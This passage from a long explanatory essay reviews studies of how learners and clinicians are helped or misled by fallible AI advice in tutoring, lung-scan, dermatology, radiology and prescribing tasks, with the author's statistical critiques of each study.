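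The group whose feedback always contained errors and the group with correct feedback both improved significantly, and by more than the group without feedback. Learners who got only faulty feedback also spent longer on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and thought harder as a result.

Research on teaching makes it plausible that learners can gain skill from AI's mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites studies in which students looked for and corrected the mistakes in a worked solution, which can give them a deeper understanding than studying correct solutions alone. But those students knew the solution was wrong and were asked to fix it, while someone who asks a chatbot for help usually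 expects a right answer.

The mathematics result has other weaknesses. The questions before and after were identical, so a learner who had worked out one answer could score well without being able to solve a new problem. Learners can also pick up the right method from feedback that gets the arithmetic wrong.

The group whose feedback was half wrong may be the most relevant to real chatbots, and the abstract reports no significant gain for it. One possible reason is that learners can come to distrust feedback that is always wrong, but when only half of it is wrong they have to work out which parts to trust. This is speculative, because a significant gain in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differed. The abstract also contradicts itself about how useful people found the feedback. One sentence says the group with all-wrong feedback rated it most useful, and another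 says usefulness declined as errors increased, so the ratings can't support any conclusion.

Physics students also learned from an AI that was often wrong. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, recruited 165 students partway through an introductory university course and analysed data from 141. The students took a 30-question test about forces and motion, designed to expose common misconceptions. For each question they got wrong, they then explained their reasoning and had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half discussed the question itself, and the other half discussed a historical figure in physics. Finally, everyone took a different test of the same concepts.

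Both groups started at about 51%. Students who had discussed the physics rose to 73.2%, and those who had discussed history rose to 62.7%. GPT-4o was itself weak at physics, scoring 59% on the first test with written descriptions of the diagrams and 49% with the diagrams themselves. The researchers had told students to treat it as a peer that could get up to 40% of the questions wrong.

Six physics graduate students then graded all 822 physics conversations and found at least one definite error in nearly 20% of them. The AI explained the key concept clearly in about 55% of conversations, touched on it in 25%, left it out in 9% and got it wrong in 11%. Yet students were about equally likely to answer the matching question on the final test correctly in all four cases. Weijers and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking a problem through in conversation matters more than the quality of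 the explanation.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The AI got the concept wrong in only about 90 conversations, so a difference of ten points could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also didn't choose which students got bad explanations, and the questions that confused the AI may not have been the ones that confused students. In 6% of conversations, the student accepted the AI's explanation and appeared to learn the concept incorrectly. The control group talked about history, so the experiment shows only that discussing physics with a fallible AI is better than not discussing it. It had no group with an accurate tutor, which it would have needed to measure the effect of the errors.

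Unlike most chatbot users, both groups in the physics experiment also knew which of their answers were wrong before the conversation began. A student who has just learned that her answer is wrong has a reason to question her idea, and an AI that defends that idea will contradict something she knows.

Some students are good at spotting an AI's mistakes when that is their only task. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to mechanics and electromagnetism problems, two correct and two wrong. The students rejected one wrong solution 95% of the time and the other 89%. They were more likely to reject a correct solution (21%) than to accept a wrong one (8%). The paper states at one point that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting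 correct ones, but its counts show the opposite.

These students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the subjects, and they had to say whether each solution was correct. The experiment therefore measured how well people can catch errors when they look for them, not what they would have learned from the solutions.

Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting hallucinations (a correlation of −0.36). But the detection score included students' judgments of all four solutions, and in 16 of their 22 mistakes, students rejected a correct solution. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether frequent users were too trusting or too suspicious.

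### Learning to read lung scans

The best evidence that people can learn real skill from an imperfect AI comes from He and colleagues, who ran two field experiments with 576 medical novices at a large teaching hospital in China. The novices heard a one-hour lecture about lung disease and then watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. Afterwards they judged whether the growths on 30 new scans were benign or malignant. Surgery and laboratory analysis had confirmed the malignant cases, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign ones.

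The AI was trained on more than 40,000 patient cases. It outlined the growth in green and gave the probability that the growth was malignant, along with seven measurements such as volume and location. It classified 25 of the 30 test scans (83%) correctly. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, and the top 3% won a prize of about $29.

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 336 novices to have the AI during the workshop, during the 30 test cases, during both or during neither. The table shows the results. The false alarm rates are calculated from the other two columns, which is possible because half of the scans were malignant.

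| AI help | Correct diagnoses | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 21% | 43% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 25% | 33% |
| Test cases only | 75.5% | 29% | 20% |
| Both | 81.3% | 17% | 21% |

Novices who had the AI only in the workshop took the test without it and scored 3.2 points higher than novices who had never had it (p = .034). After ten examples, they got about one more scan in 30 right. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, as the average mismatch fell from 13.6 points to 10.2. In contrast, people who got false answers about films from a chatbot became far too confident.

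However, novices who had the AI only during the test cases missed more cancers, 29% instead of 21%, though they raised fewer false alarms. Novices who had it only in the workshop may have shifted the same way, but their increase in missed cancers could have been due to chance. A missed cancer is usually much worse for a patient than a false alarm, so a doctor with higher overall accuracy isn't necessarily safer. Only the group that had the AI in both phases raised fewer false alarms without missing a larger share of the cancers.

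Even with the AI's help, novices did worse than the AI alone, which judged 83% of the scans correctly. Novices who had the AI only during the test cases rejected its correct verdicts 23% of the time, compared with 16% for those who had also had it in the workshop.

When the AI was wrong, both groups rejected its verdict about two-thirds of the time. He and colleagues treat the difference between this rate and the rate for correct verdicts as evidence that novices could tell good advice from bad, but someone who ignored the AI would produce a similar pattern. Novices without AI were right 68% of the time. If they did equally well on the five scans that the AI misread, they would have disagreed with 68% of its wrong verdicts and 32% of its correct ones. Novices who had the AI only during the test cases rejected 67% and 23%. On that assumption, the AI's correct advice helped these novices and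 its wrong advice did almost no harm.

Study 2 tested whether using the AI as a tool could also teach people. One group of 80 novices had the full AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it. On the last 15 scans, they got 87.7% right, compared with 77.8% for novices who had never had the AI. They also caught more of the cancers, and their confidence was closer to their accuracy. By contrast, the students who lost a version of GPT that gave complete solutions did worse at mathematics than students who had never had it.

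Like the building experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, this study compared help from a mostly accurate AI with no help, in this case on the first 15 scans. A list of confirmed diagnoses might have taught the unaided novices as much as the AI taught the others, or more. The results show that exposure to a fairly accurate AI can be good practice, but not that it is better than other practice.

They also don't show that novices avoided learning the AI's mistakes. He and colleagues measured total accuracy and how often novices made the same mistakes as one another, but not whether unaided novices repeated the AI's errors. A person can learn a useful skill and a false rule at the same time. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample task, people kept making an AI's mistake about one kind of sample while judging the mirror-image samples almost perfectly. If an AI teaches a trainee to recognise most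 cancers but overlook one unusual type, her average accuracy could rise while patients with that type do worse.

### Why shared mistakes matter

Hospitals often ask several doctors for an opinion because one may catch what another has missed. This works best when doctors make different mistakes. Suppose five readers each misjudge 20% of scans, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong when at least three of the five are wrong:

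10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

So the group is wrong on 5.8% of scans, much less often than any of its members. Now suppose that all five learn from the same AI, which cuts each reader's error rate to 15% but leaves them all making the same errors. The majority is then wrong on 15% of scans, more than twice as often as before, even though every reader has improved. If the readers had reached 15% while still making errors independently, the group would be wrong on only 2.7% of scans.

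The dermatology trainee's false rule about rulers would be especially hard to catch in a clinic where everyone had trained with the same program. A colleague giving a second opinion would see the ruler, worry for the same reason and confirm the diagnosis. The agreement would look like extra evidence, even though both opinions came from the same mistake.

Real readers fall between these extremes. He and colleagues combined their participants' answers into imaginary committees of three people from the same group, then compared the majority's accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent.

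| AI help | One reader | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Study 1: workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Study 1: test cases only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Study 1: both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Study 2: none | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Study 2: first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Study 2: reduced help in workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

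The Study 2 figures cover only the last 15 scans, which everyone read alone. In both studies, AI help in the workshop raised the accuracy of individuals and committees by similar amounts. AI help with actual cases improved committees' accuracy more than individuals'. In Study 1, it added 7.7 points to the average reader's score and 12.1 points to the committee's.

He et al. conclude that AI help during training makes novices think more alike. Their data support the weaker claim that AI help during training leaves novices' errors about as similar as they would be without it, while AI help during the test cases makes errors more varied. When a novice without AI misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 people in the group misread it too. That number was 41 for people who had AI in the training workshop and 26 for people who had it during the test cases.

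These numbers fall partly because people with AI help made fewer mistakes overall. If each group's mistakes had been spread randomly over the scans, the figures would have been about 27, 24 and 20. The observed overlap was about 1.8 times the random level without AI, 1.7 times with AI in the workshop and 1.3 times with AI during the test cases. The committee results are slightly less favourable to the workshop, because shared errors lowered its committees' scores by 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 points for those without AI.

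Without AI, novices probably make so many of the same mistakes because the same scans are hard for all of them. An AI that gets most of those scans right removes many of the shared mistakes, and the rest depend more on who follows its advice. This benefit depends on people not copying the AI. If everyone had accepted all its verdicts, every committee would have misjudged the same five scans and scored 83%, about the same as committees whose members had the AI only during the test cases, and less than committees whose members had it in both phases.

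### What could reconcile the results?

These experiments differ in too many ways for any single factor to fully explain why they disagree, but it probably matters how easily learners can see an error. Learners can test the answer to an equation, much as people could test the answer about the sourdough starter, but a beginner in statistics can't test a false definition that way. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. Many said they look for answers that are illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, a method that misses plausible errors.

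Students also described checking answers, but nearly a third of their comments about checking involved going back to the same model, for instance by asking the question again. Asking again can expose a guess that changes each time, such as a made-up birthday, but not a consistent error. When Deutsch and Oca put 20 mechanics questions to GPT-5.1 a hundred times each, it gave the same wrong answer to two of them every time, so a student who asked again would have become more confident in the mistake.

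Learners also notice an error more easily when it counts against them. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* separates two mistakes an AI grader can make, marking a right answer wrong and marking a wrong answer right. A student has a reason to recheck a correct answer that was marked wrong, but she will probably move on if her wrong answer was marked right.

Rare errors may be harder to catch, so improving a chatbot from terrible to fairly good could increase the number of false things people learn from it. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and a learner catches 15% of the errors. She accepts eight or nine false answers. If the chatbot got 50 wrong, she might become suspicious and catch 90% of the errors, and then she would accept only five. She would also get fewer correct answers, so the worse chatbot wouldn't necessarily be the better teacher. Of these experiments, only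 the one by Steinbach and colleagues varied how often feedback was wrong, and its results fit this idea but don't establish it.

Suspicion alone doesn't explain the results. The statistics learners had a button for reporting errors and a bonus for using it, yet they missed most of them, while the engineering students caught nearly all of theirs. The engineering students knew more about their subject and only had to judge four solutions, whereas the statistics learners were trying to understand new material and check it at the same time. Making the chatbot sound less certain had mixed effects on learning in a follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

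Prior knowledge seems to help people spot errors, but the evidence that it protects their learning is mixed. In the statistics study, the chatbot's errors harmed learning more among people who knew less about the subject. In the mathematics experiment, people with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how feedback affected their learning. Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, suggests introducing chatbots when students are preparing for a test, not when they are first learning a concept. The lung-scan results complicate that advice, because those novices benefited from learning from the AI after only a one-hour lecture.

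This difference may be partly due to what the AI leaves for the learner to do. He and colleagues argue that their novices learned because the scan stayed in view beside the AI's diagnosis, so they could connect the diagnosis with what they saw. A chatbot that writes a finished solution lets people skip that step. They cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library later understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The problem was greatest among those who had let the AI write or debug the code for them. Professional Go players, by contrast, made better decisions in tournaments after studying the moves of a stronger program.

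The AI may not need to name the features that matter. In the Study 2 workshop, one group used a reduced version that outlined the growth and gave the probability of cancer but left out the seven measurements. These novices later scored 4.7 points higher than novices without AI. He and colleagues describe this benefit as smaller than the one from the full version in Study 1, but that was only 3.2 points. The two studies used different people and counted different scans, so comparing them can't show which version teaches better. Study 2 does show that people can learn from marked examples without a list of reasons.

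The green outline probably helped because it surrounded the growth, which is what a doctor should examine on a lung scan. A novice who looks there can start to notice the growth's shape and density for herself. If the dermatology program highlights the ruler, the trainee can learn a false connection in the same way.

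## Do experts catch the AI errors that novices miss?

A senior dermatologist would probably ignore the highlighted ruler, because she already knows what a melanoma looks like. Researchers have tested this resistance by giving wrong AI advice to people with different amounts of training. Experts usually end up with more right answers than novices, but in several experiments they also abandoned many correct answers of their own.

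### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin disease

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

One group saw only the AI's label and a confidence score. The other groups also got a heat map, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the AI's help.

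| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had followed it just as often, explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the other kinds of help would have lowered it by about 3.

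The explanations matched ambiguous features to the textbook criteria for the wrong diagnosis more often than they invented signs of disease, which they rarely did. When the AI called one unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, the explanation said the mole's halves didn't match. Harmless moles can be lopsided too, but a lay person may not know that. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious explanations might have misled fewer people.

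The physicians had a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without a list of options or the patient's history. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. Written explanations helped them least, though the differences between the kinds of help could be due to chance. The explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong, whereas lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy.

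Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice, but these physicians' accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with, so it could not fall far. The AI was right about 80% of the time, so a 21-point overall gain means that correct advice raised their accuracy by about 27 points. This required them to adopt the AI's correct diagnosis in about 30% of cases. If they had adopted its wrong diagnoses equally often, they would have lost 30% of their 11.5%, or about 3.5 points, which the experiment could easily have failed to detect. Replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy at all.

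Xu and colleagues provide a more informative comparison because they gave the same cases to physicians and 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more. The researchers called people "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and this share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (p = .037). People who knew less about skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. But this measure partly reflects ability. The AI got only two or three cases wrong, so someone who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of missing all of them and being counted as deferential.

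The experiment also had half the participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, while the other half saw it from the start. Both groups ended up equally accurate overall. But among physicians who got written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its answer from the start. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance. It may be one, but the 153 physicians were spread over eight versions of the experiment, so 19 points is a difference of three or four people.

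### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Radiologists working in their own field did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the ratings up. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

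| Radiologists | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, inexperienced and very experienced participants were similarly accurate. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would miss how differently they handle the AI's errors.

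These figures compare cases where the AI's suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, as Inside Precision Medicine makes clear. The gap therefore includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Many accounts describe it as a fall in accuracy, although the figures don't compare the same readers with and without AI.

A simple model can separate copying from skill. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion on a share f of the mammograms and judges the rest herself, with a probability u of being right. Her accuracy is then:

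with right suggestions: f + (1 − f) × u

with wrong suggestions: (1 − f) × u

The difference between the two is f, the share of the AI's suggestions that radiologists copied. If the mammograms were equally hard, inexperienced radiologists copied about 60% of the suggestions and very experienced ones about 37%. When they judged for themselves, the inexperienced were right about 49% of the time and the very experienced about 72%. So the very experienced did better partly because they copied less and partly because their own judgment was better.

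By the same reasoning, the lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues copied about 23% of the plain labels and 35% of the labels that came with written explanations. Very experienced radiologists seem to have copied about as often as lay people who read an explanation, so the physicians in one study probably weren't just more resistant to AI than the radiologists in the other. The radiologists were good at their task, so the wrong answers they copied often replaced right ones, while the physicians were usually wrong anyway.

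The trust-building cases may also have made the radiologists more willing to copy the AI, but another experiment suggests that such cases don't always have that effect on experts. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine doctors look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Each doctor read every scan twice, once with a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers first showed the doctors five cases that the AI had got right, and told them to look at the AI's markings before the original images.

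In half of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. When three residents with at most a year of neuroradiology experience read these scans without the AI, they were certain in 63% of readings that the marked spot had no aneurysm. With the AI, that fell to 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms instead of 9. For three general radiologists, the share fell from 60% to 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. For three neuroradiologists, it was 63% with and without the AI.

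The neuroradiologists may have resisted partly because the program's advice was easy to check, though each group had only three people. The program marked a spot on a vessel, and a specialist could look there and recognise a normal loop or branch. A BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image, so the radiologist has to reassess the image to check it. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than with others, but nobody has tested it directly.

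Experts have less to check when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. In the aneurysm study, many readers said they assumed the program was designed to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might overlook.

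### More years of practice, fewer errors?

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) avoided two problems in the experiments on skin and mammograms by giving everyone the same task and measuring how well they did without AI. In Sweden, 259 medical students and primary care doctors classified 21 photographs of eardrums as showing a normal ear, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum. They then went through the photographs again with made-up AI suggestions, three of which were wrong. The table shows their accuracy on those three photographs.

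| Clinical experience | Without AI | With wrong suggestion | Proportion of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors were still the most accurate, but they lost 20 points, slightly more than any other group. As a share of their accuracy without AI, students lost half and the two most experienced groups lost about a third. Experience therefore seems to have reduced copying at first but made little difference after that. Hedman and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

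Everyone in this experiment had diagnosed the same photographs alone a few minutes earlier, but this was not enough to protect them. When people had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong diagnosis 54% of the time. The three photographs the AI got wrong were harder than the other 18, though, so people may have been unsure of many of their right answers.

A smaller study of X-rays weakly suggests the same. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to judge whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an injury. Participants then saw the AI's heat map, and finally its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among radiographers. These figures are based on just 53 final judgments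 by students and 39 by radiographers, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

The students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis significantly more often than the radiographers did, in 33% of responses compared with 19%. The heat map alone also seems to have hurt students more. On examinations that showed an injury, students' accuracy fell from 63% to 51% with the heat map, while radiographers' accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

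### A diagnosis already in mind

In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician can notice a bad explanation because she "already has a diagnosis in mind" and compares the AI's reasoning with her own training, while a novice uses the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

Bayes' rule shows how a senior dermatologist could catch an AI error that a trainee misses, even if both trust the AI equally. Suppose an AI is right five times out of six, for melanomas and harmless moles alike. Its answer "melanoma" is five times as likely for a melanoma as for a harmless mole, so anyone who hears it should multiply their odds of melanoma by five. The trainee has no idea, so she starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends up at 5 to 1, or 83%, and says melanoma. The senior dermatologist recognises a harmless pattern, so she starts at 10%, or 1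 to 9, ends up at 5 to 9, or 36%, and keeps her diagnosis of a harmless mole.

If the same dermatologist had started at 30% because the mole was unusual, she would have ended up at 68% and changed her mind. So even experts who reason well will follow a wrong AI when they are unsure. This fits the results for the eardrum photographs, where even the most experienced doctors were right only 56% of the time on their own.

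On this account, knowledge of the particular problem should protect people, rather than professional status or general experience. One way to test this is to look at experts working outside their specialty. The general radiologists in the aneurysm study were fully qualified but less specialised than the neuroradiologists. The AI's false alarms swayed them somewhat, though less than they swayed the residents. This fits the account, but the groups were tiny.

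DHInsights describes another experiment, in which Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues asked doctors to judge how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one version, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors failed to notice that it did nothing. Their results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study. The doctors' training apparently gave them no independent answer to compare with the AI's classification, so they had to learn from the outcomes, and they were no better at that than lay people.

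Some theorists expect experts working just outside their field to do worse than novices, because familiar-looking problems make them overconfident. Mars (2026) makes this argument in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* but presents no new data, and none of these experiments found such a reversal.

Experts can also avoid an AI's errors by ignoring it. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The dermatologists kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but corrected themselves only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by about one point. More experienced dermatologists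 relied on the AI less.

By these figures, the dermatologists abandoned 14% of their right answers after bad advice and 10% of their wrong answers after good advice. Someone who was catching the AI's errors would abandon a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a small shift could turn a cautious right answer into an error. The dermatologists also moved their ratings slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice. Still, reporting only that they kept 86% of their right answers after bad advice would make them look much better at spotting errors than they were.

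Ignoring the AI can't explain the experts' results in the eardrum and X-ray studies, because experts benefited when its suggestions were right. With correct suggestions, doctors with at least 11 years of experience improved by 16 points on the eardrums, from 71% to 87%, compared with 14 points for students. Correct advice also helped qualified radiographers at least as much as student radiographers.

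### When the right answer is on the page

Experts don't always use the correct answer, even when it is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist stating which of the five answers were correct. Half of the teachers saw a version with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked them all to give their own mark.

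When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points away from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. This 14% difference grew to 22% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. The effect of the label didn't vary significantly with teaching experience either.

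Most of the teachers' error occurred whichever label they saw, so the AI label accounts for only a small part of it. Sánchez describes a similar result with physicians, whose accuracy fell about equally whether they thought the wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. Experts may therefore follow a wrong AI partly because they are reluctant to overrule any earlier judgment. The first experiment tested only teachers, so it can't show whether novices would be more reluctant.

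### What an expert does and what she believes

Apart from the treatment study, which asked doctors what they had concluded from the evidence, these experiments measured decisions people made while viewing the AI's answer or just after seeing it. They didn't test people later on new cases without the AI, so they can't show whether experts are less likely than novices to learn an AI's mistakes.

A doctor can follow the AI without believing it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, because of the legal risk, they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports something similar among residents reading breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed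 their plan for the patient to fit the AI. They had read the image correctly, so we can infer little from the wrong decision about what they had learned.

Bauer and colleagues did test what experts believed once the AI was no longer available. Their property professionals still believed the misleading link between Green voters and prices, but they gave little weight to explanations that contradicted beliefs they held confidently. A dermatologist who is certain that rulers are irrelevant would probably learn nothing from an AI explanation that highlighted one. If she already suspected that pinker skin was a bad sign, a program that made the same mistake could convince her.

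## Who loses most when the AI is wrong?

Who loses most depends on how loss is measured. Researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice, measure how far their accuracy falls below their accuracy without AI, or test which false beliefs they still hold after they stop using it. In the Swedish experiment with eardrum photographs, medical students lost the largest share of their accuracy, but the most experienced doctors lost the most percentage points. A beginner who would have been wrong anyway can follow every wrong suggestion and lose almost no accuracy, yet become more confident in a false belief.

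### Prescribing drugs with GPT-4o

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 exam cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was right. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The more points they put on the right drug, the more money they earned. GPT-4o's advice was right 73.4% of the time, and students were told in the instructions that it was right more than 70% of the time.

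About half the students, chosen at random, also read an explanation. One case was a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o assigned 70% to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate. The explanation covered his blood results and included the argument that patients at very high risk should get a statin first.

When GPT-4o was right, students who saw only its advice put 87.4% of their points on the correct drug, and those who also read an explanation put 93.7% there. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered the share on the correct drug from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because GPT-4o was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points overall. They also made students more certain, whether or not the advice was right.

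When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations hurt almost only the students who had first chosen the right answer. Those students ended up with 35.7% of their points on the right drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one. For students whose first choice was also wrong, the figures were 4.9% and 3.6%, so they had few points on the right drug to lose.

The same issue affects another of the paper's conclusions. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw GPT-4o's top two drugs with probabilities, as in the case of the heart patient. Probabilities might have made students more careful, but misleading explanations cost those students 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm worse. Yet students who saw probabilities were also more accurate to begin with, at 18.2% compared with 10.4%.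 Even after reading a misleading explanation, they had 11.6% of their points on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for the others. They fell further and still ended up less wrong. (They also followed correct advice slightly less.)

### Equal trust, unequal losses

Khanna and colleagues account for their results with a version of Bayes' rule. They assume that GPT-4o's explanations are equally convincing whether its advice is right or wrong, so a convincing explanation is no evidence that the advice is right. People treat it as evidence anyway. In the model, they multiply the weight they give to the AI's recommendation by

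e^(λq)

where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the person. If λ is 0, the explanation has no effect. A factor of about 1.4 is enough to make an AI that is right 73% of the time count as one that is right 79% of the time.

Khanna and colleagues used how far students moved their points to infer how accurate they thought GPT-4o was. When its advice was wrong, this figure averaged 79% with an explanation and 76% without one. Students therefore trusted it too much in both cases, and slightly more when they saw an explanation.

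Suppose an AI recommends the wrong one of two options to three people who all treat it as 79% accurate. Under Bayes' rule, each person divides her odds of the right answer by 0.79/0.21, or about 3.8. One of them is competent but unsure, and starts with a 60% belief in the right answer, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Her odds fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a 29% belief in the right answer.

| Person | Belief in the right answer before | Belief after the wrong advice | Points lost |
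|---|---|---|---|
| Competent but unsure | 60% | 29% | 31 |
| Novice | 20% | 6% | 14 |
| Sure expert | 95% | 83% | 12 |

All three trusted the AI equally, but only the competent but unsure person changed from a right answer to a wrong one. The expert kept her right answer. The novice was already wrong, but she is now 94% sure of something false, which puts her further from the truth than either of the others. A study that counted only correct answers would miss this harm.

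In this example, the competent person would have changed her answer even if she had correctly judged the AI to be 73% accurate, because her confidence in her original answer would still have fallen to 36%. With two options, a person switches whenever she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than she is. Overrating the AI's accuracy at 79% therefore changes the final answer only for people who start out between 73% and 79% sure. Someone who starts at 75% would end up at 53% if she judged the AI's accuracy correctly, and at 44% if she overrated it. Most of the harm in the example comes from the wrong advice, and the explanation adds to it.

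Other studies disagree about whether convincing explanations make errors harder to catch. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers. People found explanations written afterward, independently of how the model reached its answer, more helpful than the model's own reasoning.

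*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared kinds of help with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations from a language model led people to accept correct AI answers most often (89.2%) and also to correct wrong ones most often, though still less than half the time (47.5%). LSAT questions test reasoning and usually supply the facts, so a careful reader can find the flaw in an argument. A medical student can't check a claim about a drug that way unless she already knows the drug.

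### Competent but unsure students

Khanna and colleagues also split students at the median on competence (how often their first choice was right) and on confidence (how heavily they concentrated their points on one drug). The table shows how explanations changed the share of points on the right drug. The last column combines the two effects for an AI that is right 73% of the time.

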